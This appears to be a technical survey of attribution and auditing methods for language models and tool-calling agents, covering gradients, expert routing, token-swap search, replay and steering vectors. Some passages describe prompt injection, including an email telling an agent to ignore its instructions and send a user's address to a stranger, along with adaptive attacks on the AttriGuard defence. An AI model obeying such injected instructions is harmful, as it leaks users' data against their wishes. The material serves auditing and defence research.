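For text, integrated gradients usually follows a straight line from the embedding of a padding token to the embedding of the actual word, and almost none of the points between them match any word's embedding. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that gradients at these points can be misleading because the model never learned to process such inputs.

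For a smooth model, using intermediate points still gives the correct total. On the line from (0, 0) to token A, the slope falls steadily from 2 to −4, so its average is −1. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives −3, the actual change. The intermediate points matter when several words change together, because the path then determines how the total is divided among them. For a single swap, one extra run of the model gives the exact change without a path.

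Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. From the current word, it searches the nearest neighbours in the embedding table for an "anchor" word that lies roughly between the current word and the baseline. Every coordinate must move steadily towards the baseline, so the method corrects any anchor coordinate that is not between those of the current word and the baseline. For example, if a coordinate is 0.8 for the word, 0 for the baseline and 0.9 for the anchor, a path with 30 steps uses 0.8 − 0.8/30 = 0.773 instead. The method then repeats the search from the anchor. To score a word, it multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next one and adds up the products.

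Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three BERT-type models and three datasets of film reviews. They replaced the highest-scoring 20 percent of words with padding and measured the change in the predicted class's log probability. Their method produced a larger drop than any of the four older gradient methods in eight of the nine model and dataset pairs. With DistilBERT on one dataset, the average change was −1.259, compared with −0.950 for integrated gradients. This means the probability typically fell to 28 percent of its original value with their method and 39 percent with integrated gradients.

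The paper reports that the advantage in these eight settings holds on every measure, but its own results contradict this. In all three settings that used BERT itself, an older gradient method did better on sufficiency, which measures how much the probability changes when only the highest-scoring words remain.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. With DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews, the straight line scored −0.446, random anchors from the whole vocabulary scored −0.834, and the best version of the method scored −0.878. About 90 percent of the gain therefore did not depend on the search. The correlation between a path's distance from real words and the quality of its explanations averaged only 0.32 across settings, ranging from −0.68 to 1.00.

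### Scores based on curvature

Since curvature causes the error in first-order estimates, an obvious remedy is to measure it. HETA scores each input token with

gate × (½ · curvature + ½ · information loss)

The gate measures how much attention can flow from the token to the word being predicted. The curvature term estimates the size of the token's entries in H, using random vectors because the full matrix would be too large. The information loss is how much the model's predicted distribution changes when the token is masked.

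On a test that places distracting sentences between related words, HETA had a reported faithfulness score of 10.3 for GPT-J, compared with 2.05 for the best competing method and 1.87 for integrated gradients. For Llama-3.1-70B, the reported scores were 9.9 for HETA, 1.55 for the best competitor and 0.13 for integrated gradients, although HETA computed curvature only in that model's last six layers.

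Another test joins an irrelevant story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The score is the attribution given to the passage minus the attribution given to the story. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J, and integrated gradients scored −0.34. The paper defines both attributions as shares of a total of 1, and HETA's attributions are nonnegative, so its score could not exceed 1 under that definition and the published numbers must use some other scale.

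These results are stronger evidence for the combined score than for curvature. Masking a token and rerunning the model is a finite-change test, and faithfulness is also measured by perturbing the input and recording how the output shifts, so a method that includes such a test has an advantage over one that uses only gradients. Removing any of the three parts lowered the results, however, so curvature seems to contribute something.

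But the curvature term does not measure contribution. The lemma gives a correction to a first-order score, but the final formula has no first-order term. If a model's output is 5x, its curvature is zero, so the term is 0 even though x completely determines the output. Curvature is also 0 in the flat part of a ReLU and on either side of a jump.

### How expert routing works

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses which experts process each token. Every model with public weights in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard used this design when Li and Wicker (2026) wrote *Variational Routing*. If u is the token's internal vector, W the router's weights and E₁, E₂ and so on the experts, the standard version computes

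l = uW

p = softmax(l)

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(u), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

As with other top-k steps, the gradient of y covers only the chosen experts and their weights pᵢ.

Suppose three experts have router scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the model uses the top two, and the experts would return 1, 4 and −6. A softmax over all three scores gives weights of 0.588, 0.216 and 0.196, and the output is 0.588 × 1 + 0.216 × 4 = 1.45. The gradient with respect to the third score is −0.28 even though the third expert is unused, because raising its score lowers the other two weights. An auditor would therefore expect an increase of 0.11 in the third score to lower the output by 0.03.

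The third score would then be 1.01, so the third expert would replace the second, and the output would drop by 2.16 to −0.71. If the third expert returned 4 instead of −6, the drop would be only 0.02. The gradient at the starting point is the same in both cases, since it contains no information about what the third expert would return. (Some models apply the softmax only to the chosen scores, and the gradient for the third score is then exactly 0.)

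An auditor can measure the distance to such a jump by recording the routing margin during an ordinary forward pass. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines this margin as the gap between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected one, which is 0.1 in the example. For a router that uses one expert, *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) proves that the choice can change if the margin is below 2δ, where δ is the most that any score can move. The factor of 2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises.

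### How often routing changes

Li and Wicker added random noise to the token vectors of IBM's Granite-MoE-3B, one layer at a time. They measured the overlap between the experts chosen before and after by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap dropped sharply once the noise in each coordinate reached 0.5 percent of the average vector's length. The choice of experts was least stable in the first two layers and in three groups of later layers.

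This noise, which Li and Wicker call minute, affects every coordinate at once. For a vector of about 1,500 numbers, its total length is roughly 0.005 × √1,500 = 0.19, or a fifth of the vector's length. The experiment shows that routing changes under moderate noise, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of very small noise.

The router's design also affects how often small input changes alter the choice of expert. *L2R* (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs of several routers. A standard router kept the same top expert 97.4 percent of the time. A router that first compressed its input did so only 67.3 percent of the time, but a different scoring rule raised that to 98.5 percent. Even at 97.4 percent per layer, only about 53 percent of tokens would keep the same top expert in all of 24 layers, assuming the layers were independent.

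Changing one word can also change which experts process the other words. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 pairs of sentences, with each pair sharing a target word. All three models routed the word to less similar experts when its meaning differed between the two sentences, and this effect was larger in DeepSeek-R1 than in the two smaller Mixtral models. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an extreme example in which the experts used for "bank" were 86 percent different in a river context and a financial one. A gradient calculated in the river context holds the selection of experts fixed.

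The auditor can separate the two effects by running the altered text twice, once normally and once with every token forced through its original experts. In the three-expert example, the forced run lowers the output by 0.03, as the gradient predicts, and the remaining 2.13 comes from the change of expert. If most of a measured effect comes from rerouting, an embedding gradient can't explain it, even if the model is almost linear within each expert.

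*CertMoE* (2026) proves a limit on how much altering a text's tokens can change which experts the router picks. It hides random tokens in many copies of the text and counts how often the router picks each expert. If a copy hides every altered token, the router makes the same choice before and after the alteration, so an expert's frequency can change by no more than the share of copies in which an altered token is visible. This limits which experts can enter the top k, but only for a router that chooses by these frequencies.

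### Using gradients to choose which swaps to test

Testing all 5 million single-token swaps in a 100-token GPT-2 prompt would take 5 million runs. An auditor can instead use one backward pass to shortlist 50 replacements per position, then test them in 5,000 runs. The auditor still measures every reported effect by running the deployed model.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this approach in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They tried replacing 30 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia texts, keeping only the replacements that raised GPT-2's loss.

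| How they chose each replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 3.92 |
| One random token | 8.52 |
| The token with the best estimate | 8.91 |
| The best of 50 shortlisted tokens, after testing each | 11.03 |
| The best of 100 shortlisted tokens, after testing each | 11.65 |

Choosing the token with the best estimate was hardly better than choosing a random token, even though the random swaps did not have to raise the loss. Most of the increase came from testing the shortlist. The shortlist attack also beat single random swaps in all five other models Chan and colleagues tested.

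However, the experiment lacks the most relevant comparison, the highest-loss token among 50 chosen at random. Testing 50 candidates and keeping the one with the highest loss would raise the loss even if the shortlist were random. The loss may also be a poor match for the gradient estimate. Chan and colleagues' formula scores the altered text, so an unlikely replacement token raises the loss simply by being hard to predict, and the gradient with respect to its embedding omits this effect.

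Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used gradients to predict which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, would improve a translation if forced to attend to a particular word. They checked these predictions by measuring the real effect of every relevant combination in several small models. Average precision, which is 1 when all the useful combinations rank first, was 0.54 for EuroLLM 1.7B. Testing only the top of the ranking reduced the computation by more than 96 percent.

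Average precision depended heavily on the loss. It was 0.54 with a loss that compares the probabilities of the correct word and a wrong one, but only 0.005 with the ordinary loss for the correct word alone. For token swaps, it also seems sensible to take the gradient of the comparison that the audit is about, such as the difference between the scores for refusing and complying.

Embedding gradients are therefore a reasonable filter when the auditor can run the deployed model on every shortlisted swap and the shortlist is long enough to tolerate poor ranking. At some positions, the auditor should also test an equally long list of random swaps, because the gradients add nothing if the random list does as well. Gradients are a worse filter when routing margins are small or when a developer may have manipulated them.

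For models that sample their answers, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces a token with a close neighbour and generates several answers to each version of the prompt. It then checks whether answers to different versions are less similar than answers to the same version, and calculates a p-value for the difference. This test needs no gradients, so it can also test tokens outside the shortlist.

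A search that finds no failure may have missed one caused by a token left off the shortlist. In the two-coordinate example, a shortlist of two would contain A and B, and testing would correctly select B. But if a failure required the output to rise by 5, only D would cause it, and D would be left off the list because its estimate is −3.

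## Auditing agents that call tools

An agent runs a language model in a loop with outside programs. At each step, the model's probabilities have gradients with respect to its context, but these gradients do not carry over to the next step. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. The context consists of the user's task and all past actions and results. The model samples an action, which can contain text and tool calls, and each call names a function and its arguments. Software runs the calls and adds the results to the context. The run ends when an action contains no tool call.

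### One step of an agent

The table follows a customer-service agent through one step.

| Stage | Example | Derivative with respect to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The customer's message and the shop's records | Starting point |
| Token probabilities | 0.60 for starting a tool call, 0.40 for an ordinary reply | Exists, back to the token embeddings |
| Sampled text | A request to refund 100 dollars | 0 or none, because the model picks one option |
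| Parsed tool call | The refund function with an order number and an amount | None, because a parser reads the text |
| External result | "Refund issued" | None, because an outside program produces it |
| New context | The old context plus the call and its result | None, because the result enters as fixed tokens |

A study by He and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B made many tool calls with small syntax errors, such as a missing closing brace, which prevented the software from reading them.

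The auditor can still differentiate the log-probability of a late action with respect to every earlier token, but this treats earlier actions and results as fixed text. Suppose a customer's message leads the agent to look up an order, and the result leads it to issue a refund. The gradient can reflect the influence of the result and any direct influence of the message on the refund decision, but it omits the message's indirect influence through causing the lookup.

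### Three questions about an action

An auditor may want to know what raised the probability of the recorded action, what changed the agent's choice of action, or what changed the final outcome. Gradients computed on a fixed transcript can help answer only the first question. The auditor has to alter the context and let the agent choose again to answer the second, and also continue the run to its end to answer the third.

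Suppose the agent's score for calling the refund tool is 0.4. The score is the logit for a call minus the logit for an ordinary reply, so the call probability is σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. A greedy agent takes the more probable option, so it calls the tool whenever the score exceeds 0. The context includes sentence A, which reports that the parcel arrived broken, and sentence B, which describes the customer as loyal.

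| Context | Score | Greedy agent | Call probability under sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.4 | Calls | 0.599 |
| Without A | 0.1 | Calls | 0.525 |
| Without B | 0.2 | Calls | 0.550 |
| Without both | −0.1 | Does not call | 0.475 |

Removing both sentences stops the refund, but removing either one alone does not change the greedy agent's action. An auditor who removes one sentence at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. The changes in the score show that both sentences favoured the call and that A had more influence, but these changes alone do not show that either sentence is enough to trigger the refund.

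If the agent samples its actions, removing A lowers the call probability by 7 percentage points and removing B lowers it by 5. The auditor can measure this with four forward passes if the probabilities are readable. If only the actions are visible, the auditor needs about 360 runs of each version for a 7-point difference to reach two standard errors.

Sampling divides the score by a temperature T before the softmax, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches 0. At T = 0.1, the four call probabilities are 0.98, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.27. The slope of the call probability p with respect to the score is p(1 − p)/T. In the full context, the slope is 0.24 at T = 1 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ at T = 0.01. The inverse temperature 1/T thus acts like the steepness β of a sigmoid surrogate.

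These numbers don't measure whether the customer received the refund. A fraud check might cancel it, or an agent that did not call the tool at this step might call it at the next one.

### Differentiating the expected outcome

As with a single sampled choice, sampling makes the expected outcome of a whole run smooth. Let τ be a complete run, P(τ | x) its probability given the context x, and R(τ) a number that measures its outcome. The expected outcome is

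J(x) = Σ P(τ | x) · R(τ), summed over all possible runs

The outcome R can jump from one run to another, but x affects only the probability of each run. These probabilities vary smoothly with the embeddings unless the model itself has jumps, such as those from expert routing. With greedy decoding and a deterministic environment, one run has probability 1 until x crosses a threshold. A different run then has probability 1, so J jumps.

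The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, which gives

∇J = the average of R(τ) · ∇log P(τ | x) over sampled runs

This is the score-function estimator, named after the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability. Developers call it REINFORCE when they use it to train a model. It requires the outcome of each real run and the gradient of the log-probability of the actions in that run. The tools affect the run only through their results, so the estimator does not have to differentiate them.

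The problem with the estimator is its high variance. Suppose the shop has 1,000 dollars and a refund leaves it with 900. The expected balance falls by 100 × 0.24 = 24 dollars per unit of the refund score. In the estimator, each run with a refund contributes 900 × 0.40 ≈ 361, and each run without one contributes 1,000 × (−0.60) ≈ −599. These contributions average −24, but their standard deviation is about 470. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the true slope takes about 38,000 runs.

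Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every outcome greatly reduces the number of runs needed. It does not bias the estimate, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log P is 0. With the average balance of 940 dollars as the baseline, the contributions are about −16 and −36, and 16 runs give the same precision.

A baseline does not show which of many decisions was responsible for the outcome. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *TRACER* when training a system that shortens old tool outputs once an agent's context gets too long. Each session gave one reward for many decisions about how much of each output to keep. They therefore trained a second model to predict the consequences of each decision. Adding its predictions to the training signal raised the agent's success rate by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the shortening method.

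Another drawback for auditors is that the estimator measures the effect of tiny changes to embeddings. Deleting a sentence and rerunning the agent is a simpler way to find out what the sentence did.

### Redundant causes

Sentences A and B are redundant causes of the greedy agent's refund, because either one is enough to trigger it. Shapley values assign each sentence half the credit for that refund. When the agent samples its actions instead, the Shapley values divide the 0.12 rise in call probability into 0.07 for A and 0.05 for B.

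Sampling reveals the redundancy here only because the two contributions add up in the score. If A and B stated the same fact and the model counted it once, the call probability would stay at 0.60 after either removal. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case where every agent in a team has an identical copy. Removing any one agent then changes little because its copy can do the same work, so a test that removes one agent at a time fails to measure each agent's contribution. A reasonable method would give the two copies equal credit.

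Other attribution scores fail in different ways. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds that attention weights can give too much credit to duplicated passages. Removal tests can give nearly all the credit to the user's question, because the model can't produce a sensible answer without it, no matter what other evidence it has.

The most direct remedy is to remove passages in groups. The auditor can delete every passage that states the same fact, then look for the smallest group whose removal changes the action.

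### Explaining a recorded action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain an agent's action by hiding parts of the transcript and measuring how the action's log-probability changes. They first reveal the transcript one component at a time, where a component is a message, a thought, a tool result or a retrieved memory. A component's score is the rise in log-probability when it appears. Within the highest-scoring components, they then score each sentence s as

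[log p(full context) − log p(context without s)] + [log p(s alone) − log p(full context)]

Here p is the probability of the recorded action. The first bracket measures how much the action depends on the sentence, and the second measures how well the sentence alone supports the action.

These scores work for ranking but not for measuring contributions. In the refund example, suppose the score is 0.2 with A alone and 0.1 with B alone. The formula then gives A +0.05 and B −0.05, although B raised the call probability. The component scores also depend on order, so if two tool results contain the same fact, the earlier one can get all the credit.

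The test used eight transcripts generated by Llama 3.1 70B. In one, an email told the agent to ignore its instructions and send the user's address to a stranger, and the method correctly ranked that sentence first. Across all eight transcripts, in 94 percent of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked as a likely cause, compared with 81 percent when only one sentence was removed at a time. These percentages match 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference is probably just two cases. The annotators judged causes by reading, so the result shows agreement with human readers, not with the effects of rerunning the agent.

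One action can also need several explanations. If an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy may explain why cancelling was allowed, while an early message from the customer explains where the booking number came from. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. Its benchmark, A³Bench, contains 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the source of a parameter, the spread of a failure or the origin of unsafe behaviour.

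The method uses gradients from small open models and leaves the transcript unchanged. It presents two options, the recorded action and an alternative without the element in question, and takes the gradient of the difference between their logits. Tokens get more weight if their embeddings resemble those of the question. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 to 64 forward passes for methods that alter the input. A system combining three such models, with a language model to settle disagreements, found the right source for 64.5 percent of 1,041 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the transcript directly, found it for 60.4 percent.

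The gradients come from a different model than the one that acted. On transcripts from open models, some of the small models ranked sources better than the acting model's own gradients did, even when they were worse at reproducing the acting model's actions. This suggests that the benchmark rewards finding the passage a careful reader would cite, which may not be the one that influenced the agent. Liu and colleagues state that their traces are not causal claims about the acting model's internal computation.

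### Testing a tool call before it runs

AttriGuard, a defense against prompt injection by He and colleagues, directly tests what causes an agent's tool calls. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard pauses it and has the same model decide again from an altered context. The user's task and the agent's past actions stay the same, but another language model rewrites all the tool results to sound less like commands. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text says that the report should be sent." If the agent no longer proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard blocks the original.

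Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the second version from diverging for unrelated reasons. Rewriting all the results together also handles redundant causes, because if two emails contain the same malicious instruction, the rewrite neutralizes both. But because both change together, the test can't show which email was responsible.

On a standard benchmark, four fixed attacks succeeded 16.9 percent of the time on average against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 agent and never against a protected one. Attackers who knew the defence and had 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6 percent of cases with Gemini and 9.8 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. With the defence, an agent uses about twice as many tokens and takes about three times as long.

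The test can block legitimate calls, because rewriting can also remove information the agent needs. An agent that acted on the rewritten results completed 61.8 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6 percent when He and colleagues used those results only for the test. False alarms were more common in long runs. On travel tasks with up to 18 tool calls, the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed fell by roughly 20 percent.

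### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers often ask a language model to read the transcript of a failed run and name the step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call the step at fault the decisive error and define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2 percent of the time, and the best for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent.

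Those judges included GPT-4o and o1, and newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4 percent of runs from automatically designed systems, which average 9 steps. On runs from hand-designed systems, which average 29 steps, Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3 percent. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

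Zheng and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of small models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the step in 47.6 percent of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3 percent of the time. They conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to give it. But the classifier learned from labelled failures and the prompted model did not, so some of the classifier's advantage may come from patterns such as where errors usually occur.

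Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not establish causes, because the annotators identified decisive errors by reading logs, although the definition of such an error involves a correction and a rerun. The annotators were also unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent from a chosen step. It keeps all earlier actions, samples that step again from the same model and lets the agent continue. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the share of runs that still end badly, with a confidence interval.

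Resampling one step also resamples every later step, which can make an irrelevant step appear responsible for the outcome. Suppose a run that issued a refund has three steps: looking up the order, deciding with probability 0.60 to refund, and making the tool call. Resampling the lookup leads to a refund only 60 percent of the time, because the agent has to decide again. Resampling the decision also gives 60 percent, and resampling the call gives 100 percent. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is the decision. More repetitions can shift the attribution to a later step with a smaller effect. Resampling finds no effects in a fully greedy agent, because the same context always produces the same action. The auditor must instead change the context or force a different action.

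Shah simulated a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published total is consistent with a 30 percent chance of error at each step. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so it lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although the chance of failure cannot fall by more than 1. Shapley values divide the total effect of 0.91 equally between the two steps, and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The method recovered the known causes in both simulations, but this does not show how well it works on real agents.

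*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a correction instead of resampling it. A language model proposes three corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. Re-execution confirmed only the 201 repairs on the programming benchmark. For the other 354, a model predicted that the corrected run would have succeeded.

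A successful repair also doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, because writing the correct answer into the last step could fix almost any run, wherever the first error was. The method requires the agent to write its work in a structured format, which lowered one agent's accuracy on school maths problems from 88.1 to 75.0 percent before repairs. An audit of the structured agent may therefore not describe the original agent.

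In conversations, the user is part of the environment. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the assistant's replies and then replays the user's recorded messages. This isolates the changed reply's effect on the assistant, but a real user might have responded differently to that reply.

### Limits of replay and their remedies

The first limit is compute: resampling each step of a 20-step run 50 times takes 1,000 partial runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each piece of a single context to within a chosen error. The number of model calls depends on that error, not on the number of pieces. The guarantee relies on a stability condition, which experiments found compatible with modern language models, and the estimates were accurate on a model with 1 billion parameters.

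Auditors can also save runs by predicting effects and rerunning only the most important ones. Lin and colleagues predicted how keeping each tool output in full would change later resource use, including extra tool calls and tokens. To test the predictions, they restarted the agent from saved states with and without each change, using three matched random seeds. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and 84 percent of the predictions had the right sign. The predictions also recovered 82 percent of the three most consequential outputs, compared with 30 to 60 percent for random guessing among five to ten outputs. They are useful for choosing what to rerun, but their signs are wrong too often for an auditor to report them without a rerun.

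Randomness makes replays hard to interpret, even at temperature 0. Shah explains that hosted models can give different results because the order of floating-point operations depends on how the provider groups requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed can avoid this. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.

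They also found that an apparently perfect snapshot can give the wrong replay. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script instead of a language model. Replays from identical snapshots differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 when it was 20 percent. The snapshots did not record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers, so the replays drew different tool failures. Restoring that position made all 24 replays match the original run.

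Comparing the replays with each other would have missed the problem, because five copies of each snapshot always agreed. Checking only the final outcomes would also have missed it, because the script retried failed tools until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose that every replay study include a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between the original run and an unedited replay. If exact agreement is impossible, the study should compare the distributions of many runs. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including those of Shah and Bonagiri.

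Tools with side effects are a more basic obstacle, because replaying a refund could pay the customer twice. Shah excludes such tools and uses simulated ones. Recorded results are another option, but they don't cover calls that the altered agent makes and the original did not. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, can answer new calls, provided that restoring it works. In one test environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring the database files failed without an error until they also reset copies held in memory. AttriGuard avoids side effects by testing a call before running it, but it can't measure the call's effect on the outcome.

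The error under investigation may also have changed the environment. If an agent deleted a file and the auditor removes only the record of the deletion, the file is still missing when the agent continues. This test measures the effect of what the agent read. Measuring the full effect of the error requires restarting before the deletion. The difference can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each task started from a corrected codebase, but only 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier tasks.

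### Looking inside the model

Internal analysis can help with the narrower question of why a model called a tool instead of replying. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with a special marker, so the decision is visible in the first token. Changing one verb in a programming request, for example from "write" to "discuss", could switch the model from calling a tool to replying in text.

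Gong and colleagues collected 300 pairs of prompts in which the "write" version led the model to call a tool and the "discuss" version did not. They averaged the difference in internal activations at layer 24 to get a tool-call vector. Adding this vector to the activations for "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool, and subtracting it from those for "write" prompts stopped the call. They then tested the vector in long customer-support runs with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7 percent of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0 percent of cases where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5 percent of calls and produced none.

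This can help with redundant causes. In the refund example, A and B both raise the same score, so an auditor who could intervene on that score inside the model would change the greedy action without having to find every sentence that raises the score. Measuring the activation along the vector might also reveal influences too small to change the action. But the model still made most of the calls in the long runs after the subtraction, so the vector doesn't fully explain the decision.

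The analysis also found that the system prompt's template for writing a tool call was alone enough to make the model almost certain to call a tool, even for "discuss" requests. Without the template, the model almost never called one. An audit that removes only sentences from the user's message or the tool results would miss this influence.

These experiments require access to the model's activations, so an outside auditor of a hosted model can't repeat them. The vector also concerns only whether the model calls a tool. To learn why the agent chose a refund, or why it refunded 100 dollars instead of 10, the auditor still has to change the context and let the agent decide again.
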